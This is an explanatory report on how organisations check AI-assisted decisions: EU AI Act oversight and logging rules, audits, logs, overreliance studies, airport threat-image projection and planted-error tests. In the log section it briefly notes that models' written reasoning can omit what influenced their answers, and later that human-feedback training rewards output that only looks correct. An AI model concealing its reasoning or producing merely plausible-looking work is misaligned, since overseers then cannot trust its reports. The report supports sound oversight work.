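Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a camera image with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

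Suppose a camera at a railway station matches a traveller to a photograph of a wanted man. Two officers compare the images in separate rooms, and both must agree before anyone stops the traveller. Neither officer can persuade the other, but they see the same blurred image and know that the software reported a match. The software also picked the most similar face from a large database, so even a false match is likely to look like the traveller.

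If each officer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, 4% get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both. The officers can follow the rule exactly in either case.

The two officers could reduce the correlation between their judgments by using different evidence. One might compare the faces while the other checks whether the wanted man is already in prison or was in another city that morning. Or the second officer could receive several similar photographs without knowing which one the software had chosen, which would also show whether he could tell the faces apart.

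The Act leaves room for much weaker checks. Under its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, the person operating the system may be one of the two. National or EU lawmakers can also waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule may therefore not apply in some of the places where a false match would do the most harm.

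The two-officer check also applies only when the system reports a match. If the software fails to recognise the wanted man, neither officer has anything to verify.

### Checking the cases that the AI did not flag

If a system sends people only the cases an AI has flagged, they can't catch the ones it missed. In the Norwegian screening data in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software gave its top score to about 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If a clinic had a second person read only the top-scoring images, more than half of those interval cancers would have had just one reader.

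The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Some states have an experienced staff member check a caseworker's decision before paying the benefit. These states can't check every decision, so *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated different ways of choosing which ones to check.

In one version, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones. In another, an AI system reads the files and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that differ from those on a payslip. The AI can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file reveals it. In a combined version, reviewers check the flags first and then search the unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest.

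From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits themselves if errors reach 6% of payments. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above this level. Checking only AI flags brought 19 of them below 6%, while the combined version brought 26 below it. In Massachusetts, reviewers who followed only the flags ran out of detectable errors before reaching the target.

The combined version also typically took about one-seventh as much reviewer time as searching by risk alone. This advantage depends on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that a reviewer corrects a flagged error 80% of the time in 5 minutes, that searching one part of a file takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time, and that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect. Nobody tested a real AI system on real files. Checking flags alone was enough in 14 of the 27 jurisdictions with a narrower list of detectable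 errors, and in all 27 with a broader list.

A flag can draw a reviewer's attention away from another error in the same case. The District of Columbia, the exception in the combined version, had to eliminate about 57% of its errors by value but managed 55%, partly because reviewers who had checked a flag did not search the rest of that file.

Searching the riskiest unflagged cases finds errors, but it can't show how many remain, because those cases are not typical. An organisation needs a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate that. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases. The AI flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm errors in 600 of them. The office then checks a random 300 of the 9,000 unflagged cases and finds six errors, or 2%. It can estimate that the AI missed about 180 errors and caught 77% of the total (600/780). Because this estimate is based on only six errors, the true number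 missed could easily be anywhere from about 70 to 390. A larger sample would narrow the range. Without the sample, the office would know that 60% of the flags were right, but not how many errors the AI missed.

The people who check the sample must also use evidence that the AI did not have. In SNAP, state administrators already draw a random sample of households each month, and state auditors interview these households again and collect new information. This is how auditors found the undisclosed income in the data that Chohlas-Wood used. If they had only reread the same files, they would have missed most of it too, and the estimated catch rate would have been too high.

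## What can logs show a supervisor, and what can they not?

Interviewing a household again can reveal income that a caseworker missed, but not why she missed it. Her manager depends on the caseworker's computer records to find that out, often weeks later.

Four records can help a supervisor. The final decision is the letter, diagnosis or approved code, with a name and a date. The exchange with the AI aid contains what the worker typed and the aid's answers. The edit history shows how the text changed before the worker finished it. If the aid is an agent, an action log lists its searches and the documents it opened.

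### Reconstructing one disputed decision

Suppose a benefits office refuses a woman's claim for help with her rent because she has too much in savings. She appeals, and the caseworker's manager has to work out what happened.

He starts with the decision letter, which the caseworker signed on 4 March. It gives the woman's savings as €12,400 and the limit as €10,000. In her file he finds an insurer's letter showing that €4,000 of the money was compensation for an injury. The office's rules exclude such payments, so only €8,400 counts and the refusal was wrong. He can correct it straight away, but he doesn't know whether the caseworker or the AI aid overlooked the compensation.

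He then opens the exchange. At 10:02, the caseworker asked the aid to compare the savings with the limit and draft a refusal if they were too high. The aid produced a draft, with a note above it advising her to check whether any of the money was compensation. That was the right thing to check, but the manager can't tell whether she read the note. *RelianceScope* (2026), a study of students who solve problems with chatbots, reports that chat logs alone give little insight into how students use the answers, so the researchers also collected logs of the students' edits.

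According to the edit history, the caseworker pasted the whole answer, including the note, into her letter at 10:06. She deleted the note at 10:07, changed two words in the last paragraph and finished at 10:09. She may have checked the file and misunderstood the rule, taken the note for a standard disclaimer, or removed everything above the greeting without reading it.

The action log shows how the aid contributed to the error. The agent searched the file for "savings" and "bank", then opened two bank statements and the rule on savings. It never opened the insurer's letter, which someone had filed under "correspondence". The manager can have this search corrected and look for other claimants whose letters it missed. The log doesn't show how the agent used the documents it did open. Some models also write out their reasoning, but they can leave out things that influenced their answer.

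The manager still doesn't know why the caseworker deleted the note, or whether she had read the insurer's letter on paper the day before. If she misunderstood the rule, she needs training. If she ignores such notes because they appear on every draft, the office should change how the aid displays them. If she had 80 letters to finish that morning, the office should look at her workload. He has to ask her, and she may no longer remember, but the records let him ask about a particular minute instead of her carefulness in general.

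### Why acceptance rates mislead

Reading four records for every case takes too long, so managers may prefer a single figure, such as the share of the AI aid's answers that a person accepts. A very high share looks like automation bias.

Suppose the aid gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. A perfect checker rejects those 20 and accepts the other 980, or 98%. A second checker rejects 20 cases at random, so he also accepts 98%. Each error has a 2% chance of being rejected, so he catches 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 errors on average, and about two times out of three he catches none.

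The acceptance rate combines two things that a manager needs to know separately. Let e be the share of cases that the aid gets wrong, c the checker's catch rate and f the share of correct answers that he wrongly rejects. The acceptance rate is then:

1 − ec − (1 − e)f

Even if the manager knows e, he can't work out both c and f from the acceptance rate alone. When e is 2% and the acceptance rate is 98%, the catch rate c could be anything from 0 to 100%.

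Changes in the acceptance rate are also hard to interpret. If the supplier improves the aid so that it makes five errors in 1,000 cases instead of 20, the acceptance rate of a checker who catches every error rises from 98% to 99.5%. A manager watching for complacency might then warn that checker unnecessarily.

If a manager has a good estimate of how many errors the aid makes, the acceptance rate sets an upper limit on the share of those errors that a checker has caught. If the aid makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and someone rejects only five cases, that person has caught at most a quarter of the errors. Someone who accepts all 1,000 has caught none. A manager can therefore identify a poor checker from a high acceptance rate, but can't identify a good checker from a lower rate.

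Reading time has a similar weakness. A log records the same time for a checker who spends a minute comparing each letter with the file and one who leaves each letter open for a minute while talking on the phone. Even time spent looking can mislead, since the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot missed more defects without working faster. A four-second approval of a ten-page report is more informative, although the checker may have read a printed copy.

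A caseworker who edits more of a letter may even have checked it less well. Suppose the only error in a 300-word letter is the deadline for an appeal. One caseworker corrects the date and changes nothing else, editing about 0.3% of the words. Another rewrites 60 words, or 20%, to make the letter friendlier but leaves the wrong date in place.

All three figures are more useful when someone knows which cases contain errors, because a manager can then count caught errors and false alarms directly. An office can identify such cases by auditing a random sample or by planting errors.

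### Can detailed logs reveal too much reliance on AI?

Researchers have also looked for signs of overreliance in much more detailed logs. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people who worked with a chatbot. The participants ranked items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give false information, including 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip, so they could measure how far each person's final work reflected these errors.

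In the trip-planning task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often taking whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times and sometimes revised the text afterwards. Some also spent time reading the task at the start, a pattern that never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.

In the ranking task, nine people paused, typed questions or objections to the chatbot, and then adopted its wrong answers. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot and being convinced by it. A supervisor who read only the exchange could mistake the objections for evidence of careful checking. But the chatbot had instructions to defend its errors, so it may have persuaded people more often than an ordinary chatbot would.

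These patterns are not reliable enough to judge individual employees. Participants had only 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, so rapid copying may have been a sensible way to finish on time. Eighteen of the initial 154 groups of similar behaviour stood out for high or low overreliance, and the patterns varied between tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge having too little data to build a predictive model.

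Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, tried to measure how much of the work a person hands over to AI. They asked 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. Software recorded every keystroke and click, along with screenshots, and converted the recording into a list of steps. A language model then estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. If n is the actual number of steps and m the estimated number without AI, the score is:

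(m − n) / m

For example, a developer who took 150 steps for work that would otherwise have taken 250 scores 0.4. The score depends on an estimate, because the 250 steps never happened, but human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of such imagined steps as plausible.

Earlier research found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time. The new score fitted this pattern, averaging 0.451 among developers with one hour and 0.308 among those with four. Time spent with the tool and the number of interactions didn't clearly separate the groups. The share of AI-written code was also higher under time pressure, at 15.2% compared with 5.2%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. With 20 people in each group, these results are only modest evidence that the new score works better than counting AI-written code.

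A supervisor would also want to know whether developers with high reliance scores understood their own programs less well. Padmakumar and colleagues asked each developer ten questions about the finished program. Across all participants, the correlation between reliance and understanding was only −0.145, which could easily be due to chance. It was −0.44 when the researchers excluded a cluster of developers who had relied on AI fairly heavily but understood their programs well. Excluding people who don't fit a pattern usually makes it look stronger, so the second figure is weak evidence.

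The 11 people they set aside matter more to a manager. Five said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build themselves, and one described planning the work with it in a long conversation. An employer who treated every high score as a problem would flag people who were using AI to learn.

Signs of verification may be more useful than signs of heavy use. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking whether people open an AI system's sources and ask follow-up questions. Heavy reliance with little verification may be a warning even when the usual measures look fine. Opening a source seems a better sign than asking a follow-up question, because it gives people evidence from outside the conversation. The nine people who questioned the chatbot and then gave in had only its own answers to judge by.

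### How airlines and hospitals use their records

Airlines have long used flight records to supervise how crews fly. In flight-data monitoring, onboard equipment records speed, height, engine settings and much else throughout every flight. Software then flags events outside set limits, such as a hard landing or an approach that was too fast. Analysts remove false alarms caused by faulty sensors and look for patterns, such as many crews approaching the same airport too fast.

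EU rules require a flight data monitoring programme for airliners above 27 tonnes. The programme must be non-punitive and protect the people whose flights supply the data. Airlines usually let only a few people link a flight to its crew. One of them is often a pilot whom colleagues trust, who can ask the crew in confidence what happened. The protection normally has exceptions, such as gross negligence.

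Most of the evidence that monitoring helps comes from airlines that found a recurring problem, changed a procedure or their training, and then saw fewer flagged events. This is fairly good evidence that monitoring helped with that problem. It's much harder to show that monitoring prevents accidents, because accidents are rare and airlines have improved their aircraft and training over the same years.

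Hospitals use the audit logs in their electronic record systems mainly to protect patients' privacy. The logs show who opened which patient's record, when, and what they did there. US privacy rules require hospitals to record this activity and review it regularly. Privacy staff usually review the logs, and they may investigate when a patient complains or when an employee opens the record of a colleague, a relative or a celebrity. An employee who had no good reason to look can lose their job, so hospital employees have less protection than pilots do.

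An audit log is good evidence of whose account opened a record, which is most of what a privacy investigator needs. It is less useful for judging clinical work. The log could show that a senior doctor had a head scan open for 20 seconds before countersigning a junior's report, but not whether the senior doctor looked for a bleed. Catching people who snoop also doesn't show that log reviews improve medical decisions.

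To copy the airlines, an office would first need limits like theirs. Engineers can specify how hard a landing may be, but nobody has an equivalent measure for a refusal letter. The office could instead choose which events to follow up, such as a caseworker deleting a warning from the AI aid, and have a trusted colleague ask what happened. If 30 caseworkers had all deleted the same warning about compensation, the office would have good reason to redesign the warning before blaming any of them.

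### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically in logs throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The logs must help people identify risks and major unplanned changes to the system. They must also help the provider (the system's supplier) and the deployer (the organisation using it) monitor the system.

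Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty, and also requires them to monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties concern how the system functions, so they don't guarantee a record of what a person did with its answer. The benefits office could comply without keeping any edit history, and the manager would never learn that the caseworker had deleted the note. If the woman appealed after seven months, the office might already have deleted the system's logs. The duties normally wouldn't apply to a general chatbot that a caseworker uses only to polish her wording.

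Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the camera system that compares travellers' faces with photographs of wanted people. The logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor could find out which two officers confirmed a match, but not whether they judged it independently. The minimum also leaves out images that produced no match, so an auditor couldn't use it to look for wanted people the software missed. There is a good reason to leave these images out, because the police would otherwise have to store the face of everyone who walked past.

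The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the text of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged but postponed their application, partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding on benefits or identifying faces remotely | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered through the product laws in Annex I, such as many AI-based medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
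| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

For example, these duties might never apply to a hospital's existing scan-reading software if the manufacturer does not change its design and did not intend it for public authorities. Under the amendment, the European Commission may also limit some requirements for products whose own safety laws already offer equal protection, so the rules for medical devices could still change.

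### Who will read all these records?

Hopkin warned in 1982 that collecting data can become an end in itself. His example was the fault records of air traffic control systems, in which staff noted every slight occurrence without considering what the record was for. If a printout listed every fault chronologically, important items could get lost among trivial ones, and a fault that was slowly becoming more common might be impossible to spot. He wanted people to be able to retrieve just the data they needed, even for a question nobody had asked before.

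The same problem would arise in a benefits office with 40 caseworkers who each write 15 letters a day. If reading the records behind one letter takes five minutes, reading them all would take 50 hours a day. The manager could instead read only the records for letters that software flags. Suppose 12 of the 600 letters contain an error, and the software flags 60% of these and 5% of the letters without errors. The manager would then read the records for about 37 letters, which would take about three hours, and about seven of those letters would contain an error. About five letters with errors would go out unflagged, so the manager would still need to check a random sample of the unflagged letters.

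Software can also count events over time, which would address Hopkin's concern about slow trends. A steady rise in deleted warnings over three months suggests that caseworkers have stopped reading the warnings, though a single deletion may mean nothing.

### Watching staff, and what they do about it

The most informative logs are often the most intrusive. The developers in Padmakumar and colleagues' study agreed to have their screens recorded for one paid task. An employer that recorded screens all day would also collect private messages, clients' personal details and every clumsy first attempt. Employees could feel constantly judged, and some would stop asking the AI the basic questions they most need to ask.

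Monitoring can also make the figures less reliable. If a manager criticises people for accepting more than 98% of the aid's answers, they can reject a few more at random, and if the criticism is about short reading times, they can leave documents open during lunch. Both figures would improve while the checking stayed the same or got worse.

The AI Act gives employees some protection. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour, so an office that bought AI software to score its caseworkers' reliance on AI could have to log and oversee that software too.

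Employers can go further by separating learning from discipline, as airlines do. A manager might open an individual's records only after a specific event, such as an appeal, and show them to the employee before drawing conclusions. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that people could use the score to reflect on their own reliance, which wouldn't require a manager to see it. But a manager who sees only isolated events learns less about how competent each person is, and would need to find out in other ways, such as discussing cases with them.

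If employees expect punishment, they can also move the work to an unlogged tool, such as a chatbot on their own phone. The manager may then find that 300 finished words appeared in a letter at once, with no logged chatbot exchange to explain them. The caseworker could have copied them from her phone, her own notes or an old letter. Usage logs seemed incomplete even at the software company that encouraged AI, where some developers with no logged use had submitted changes labelled as AI-written. If logged use falls after managers start reading the logs, people may therefore be using AI less or hiding it better.

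An office can reduce this problem by providing a good tool and not punishing people for what they disclose. It can also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the tool. For example, it could require caseworkers to link each reason for a refusal to a document in the file, and to state whether any of the savings are exempt. A manager could check those links even if the caseworker had written the letter on her phone. In the disputed case, the question about exempt savings would have given the caseworker a reason to look for the insurer's letter before sending the refusal.

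## Can simulations and planted errors show whether checking works?

To calculate a manager's catch rate, an office has to know which letters contained errors. Real errors may be rare, and some are discovered only if somebody appeals. An organisation can avoid this problem by giving people cases whose answers it already knows.

In a simulator session, people work on invented cases, so an instructor can stage failures that would be dangerous in live work. However, everyone knows it is a test. Planted errors are known errors that the organisation mixes into ordinary work, so a checker might meet one at any time. Practice with the AI aid switched off shows what people can do alone, but not whether they notice when the aid is wrong.

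Testing people during ordinary work can produce different results from testing them in a laboratory. The National Research Council panel's 1997 report describes a study of 16 experienced operators at North American air defence consoles. Researchers added simulated aircraft, which reportedly looked the same as real ones, to live traffic and recorded how quickly the operators detected them. Laboratory experiments had often found that people become slower or miss more during a long watch. At the real consoles, this happened only on the night shift, with one size of sector and one type of aircraft signal.

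### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport security routinely uses planted targets. With threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the image again with the item removed; otherwise, staff search the bag. Screeners also get feedback when they miss a fictional weapon.

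The software typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise them for their scores.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined almost 1.2 million of these insertions, which 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional weapons had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, a difference that would raise a 79% detection rate to about 85%.

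The scores therefore measure a real skill but overstate it, because screeners found fictional weapons more often than real ones. The average score rose to around 90% over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had got used to the stored images.

Some images also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners a selection from 600 such images. In about one image in six, the weapon lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. Recognisable tests are a problem, but the effect here was small. The researchers estimate that without these images, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

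### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Fictional weapons also make targets less rare, and people miss rare targets more often. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later tests found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

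A better AI aid makes errors rarer, which can make the people who check its work more likely to miss those that remain. Suppose a manager catches 80% of the errors in his office's letters, and a better aid cuts the errors in 1,000 letters from 50 to 10. If he still catches 80%, the number he misses will fall from ten to two. If his catch rate drops to 60% because he now rarely finds any, he will miss four. That is still fewer than before, but more than the office would expect given the improvement in the aid.

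Planted errors can partly counteract this effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, students found 68.0% of the real targets when no extra targets were planted, and 75.6% when the researchers planted extra targets and gave feedback on them.

But in another experiment, where students looked for both a T and an O, planting only one of the letters made them better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. Managers in an office that plants only wrong dates may therefore get better at finding wrong dates but still overlook missing facts.

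Planting errors doesn't replace a second checker either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of using the same number of readings. Either two people searched every image, or one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images with known targets. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. People then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without. They also took longer over images in which they found nothing. The study was small, with seven pairs of first readers in each experiment, none of them radiologists.

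Earlier tests with professionals were more encouraging. Chen and Howe describe experiments in which researchers gave airport screeners and cytologists, who look for cancer in cell samples, bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Both groups became more willing to report a target and better at telling targets from harmless items. But other research suggests the effect fades within a few dozen cases.

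### Does a low catch rate mean a poor checker?

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell errors from correct work and how readily they flag something. Imagine that each letter makes a manager more or less suspicious. Letters with errors usually arouse more suspicion than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The manager flags a letter if his suspicion passes some threshold, which the theory calls his criterion. His sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

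d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is his catch rate, F is the share of correct letters he flags, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The formula assumes suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width in both groups.

Suppose Asha catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct letters, while Ben catches 50% and wrongly flags 1%. Asha's sensitivity is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Ben's is 0 − (−2.33), or about 2.3. Ben misses far more errors, yet he separates correct letters from incorrect ones slightly better. If he were willing to flag as many correct letters as Asha does, he would catch about 85% of errors.

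Ben and Asha therefore need different help. Ben's supervisor should ask why he flags so little. Perhaps caseworkers complain whenever he returns a correct letter, or he thinks he needs proof before raising a doubt. Asha already flags readily, so she needs training, more time or better information to catch more errors without returning more correct letters.

Ben's reluctance to flag letters may be reasonable. Among 1,000 letters with 20 errors, Asha catches 16 errors and wrongly flags 98 correct letters, while Ben catches 10 and wrongly flags about 10. Asha therefore catches six more errors but raises about 88 more false alarms. Checking those extra letters is worthwhile if an error could leave someone homeless, but a poor use of time if the error is a misspelt street name.

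Experience may also change how readily people act. The National Research Council panel cites a study in which expert air traffic controllers were more willing than trainees to correct a possible conflict between aircraft. The study's author thought the trainees held back because they were less certain, and suggested that training should directly address the criterion for intervening.

A test can show any of this only if it includes correct cases as well as errors. The airport's system couldn't provide a useful false-alarm rate because screeners also reject bags for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

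### How many planted errors are enough?

A catch rate from a small test can be badly wrong. If a checker catches a share p of n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a catch rate of 80%, this gives the following margins:

| Planted errors | Margin around 80% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25 percentage points |
| 50 | 11 percentage points |
| 246 | 5 percentage points |

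The formula is crude for very small tests and can give impossible catch rates, such as 105%. For someone who catches eight out of ten planted errors, a better method gives a range of about 49% to 94%, so that person could be excellent or could be missing half of all errors.

Comparing individuals takes even more data. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of the airport scores, meaning the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill. Screeners needed an average of 125 fictional weapons for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. They needed 214 for a reliability of 0.8, the minimum the researchers recommend if a score has consequences for the person. A manager who met two planted errors a month would need almost nine years to see 214.

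The numbers would differ in an office, because they depend on how much people's skills vary and how hard the errors are. But few teams could plant enough errors to rank their members fairly. A team can learn sooner which kinds of error it misses as a whole.

### What happened when researchers planted AI errors?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the work of an AI coding agent. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks its code was correct, in two it failed the automated checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

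Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor who asked whether they had checked properly would have heard a reassuring but often wrong answer. People who regularly gave AI agents long tasks were no better at finding the defects, but more skilled programmers were.

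Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. Their success rate then rose from 10 of 36 defects to 18 of 35. Feedback may have made them more careful, but they had also had more practice, and the study had no comparison group without feedback.

A visible failure seemed to make people alert only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the code had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 11 cases come from only six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks, but it fits the finding that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off.

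Education experts also missed many planted errors in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings, a sensitivity of about 1.1, far below Asha's or Ben's. They caught 55% of the ratings that were wrong by four points, but only 29% of those that were wrong by two. When they noticed an error, they often didn't change their own rating, so a test should record both what people notice and what they do.

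Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

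*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) shows how a test could measure the consequences of an error. Researchers gave people different kinds of wrong AI advice about reporting illegal online content under the EU's Digital Services Act. When the advice was too broad, they recorded whether people chose a severe measure such as removal. When a case fell outside the rules, they recorded whether people sent it down the wrong route. A benefits office could similarly distinguish an error that delays a payment from one that stops it.

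In all four studies, people checked an AI system's output directly, with no colleague in between. The findings therefore apply more to a junior doctor who reads a scan with AI help than to the senior doctor who countersigns her report.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

People who plant errors to test checkers tend to choose the kind they know how to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI for safety research, argues that AI errors may not resemble human ones, and that training on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to human judges. If so, a test made up of swapped digits and misspelt names will overstate how many AI errors checkers catch.

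An office can instead plant errors that its own AI aid has made. This makes the test more realistic, but it can include only errors that somebody noticed. Random audits can find some of the errors that people missed.

Omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to recognise what isn't there, according to *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes. AI reviewers have the same weakness. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no system found were all omissions.

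The error rate matters too. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a recent trial in which cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of an AI system's answers. People who see errors in nearly a third of cases may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so their catch rate in the experiment may be higher than it would be in practice.

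Mixing tests into ordinary work also reduces the risk that people check carefully only while someone is watching, because they know any case could be a test. Filming people works less well. Becker and colleagues cite research in which filming improved detection overall, but people still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

### Does practice without the aid preserve skill?

Airline pilots regularly have to demonstrate their skills in simulators, where instructors can stage an engine failure or switch off the autopilot. Passing shows that a pilot can cope that day, but not that the sessions preserved the skill, since the pilot might have kept it anyway. To test whether the sessions help, researchers would have to give similar pilots different amounts of practice and compare them months later.

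Many people in aviation recommend such practice from experience. In *Staying on Top of Automation*, Daeunert (2024), a former safety manager of Frankfurt's control tower, wants air traffic controllers to work regularly without new automated aids so that they can take over when an aid fails. He also argues that people can recognise a wrong suggestion only if they know how the work is done without the aid, and warns that pressure to cut costs tends to reduce training time. He gives no data on how much practice is enough. Occasional work without the aid may be too little, since the Polish colonoscopy doctors were still doing some examinations without AI when their detection rate fell.

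Working with the aid off from the start also leaves out the hardest moment, the switch from supervising a machine to controlling it. Barshi, a NASA researcher, says it is difficult to make this switch in time, especially when the machine fails silently. Simulator sessions should therefore sometimes begin with the aid working well, then have it fail without warning. A junior doctor might read 15 scans with accurate software, then one on which the software misses a bleed. If she misses it too, she can read similar scans without the software. Finding those bleeds would suggest that she can recognise one but had relied too much on the software, while missing them would suggest that she needs more practice at reading scans.

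Sessions like this also let people face a dilemma that Daeunert describes, in which a controller may later be blamed either for following a bad recommendation or for overriding a good one. In a simulator, she can try following and overriding recommendations, and discuss both choices with an instructor, before either can hurt anyone.

### A monthly test for one team

Suppose eight managers in a benefits office each check 200 AI-assisted letters a month. The office adds 12 test letters to each manager's monthly queue, six with a planted error and six without. About 3% of the letters each manager reads then contain a planted error, similar to the share of fictional weapons at airports. At five minutes a letter, the test takes each manager an hour a month.

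Two people from outside the team write the letters and the files behind them. They base the errors on real ones from appeals and audits. Each manager gets six errors: two wrong dates or amounts, two wrong rules, and two missing facts. For example, a refusal might ignore an insurer's letter about compensation. Managers get different sets of letters so that one unusually hard error doesn't distort the whole result. In the coding experiment, the share of participants who fixed a hidden defect ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task.

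No planted error may reach a real person. Airports achieve this by changing only the image of the bag. The office uses invented claimants, and its software blocks any letter or payment in their names. A coordinator keeps the list of tests and withdraws any that are still open at the end of the day. Managers who work out that a claimant is invented still can't assume that the letter contains an error, because half of the test letters are correct.

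The office tells everyone in advance that there will be tests and that it won't use the results for discipline or pay. As soon as a manager makes a decision about a test letter, the software shows the answer and the relevant document. For ordinary letters it shows nothing, so that nobody takes "this was not a test" to mean "this letter is correct".

After the first month, the results might look like this:

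| Kind of error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or amount | 16 | 15 |
| Wrong rule | 16 | 13 |
| Missing fact | 16 | 6 |
| All | 48 | 34 |

The managers caught 71% of the errors, plus or minus about 13 percentage points, and wrongly flagged two of the 48 correct letters. The overall catch rate is too imprecise to show a small improvement next month, but the gap between the catch rates for wrong dates and missing facts is unlikely to be due to chance. Telling managers to be more careful would do little to narrow that gap. The office could instead have the software list every document in the file next to the letter and mark any that nobody has opened, then see whether managers catch more missing facts over the next three months.

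A catch rate of 71% may still exaggerate how much the managers contribute, because the test puts errors straight into finished letters. In real work, caseworkers remove the most obvious errors before the managers see the letters. The office can measure the managers' contribution by planting errors earlier, in the AI aid's drafts for invented claims. Suppose it plants 100 errors over a year. The caseworkers correct 60, and the managers catch 16 of the remaining 40. Together they stop 76% of the errors, but the managers catch only 40% of those that reach them.
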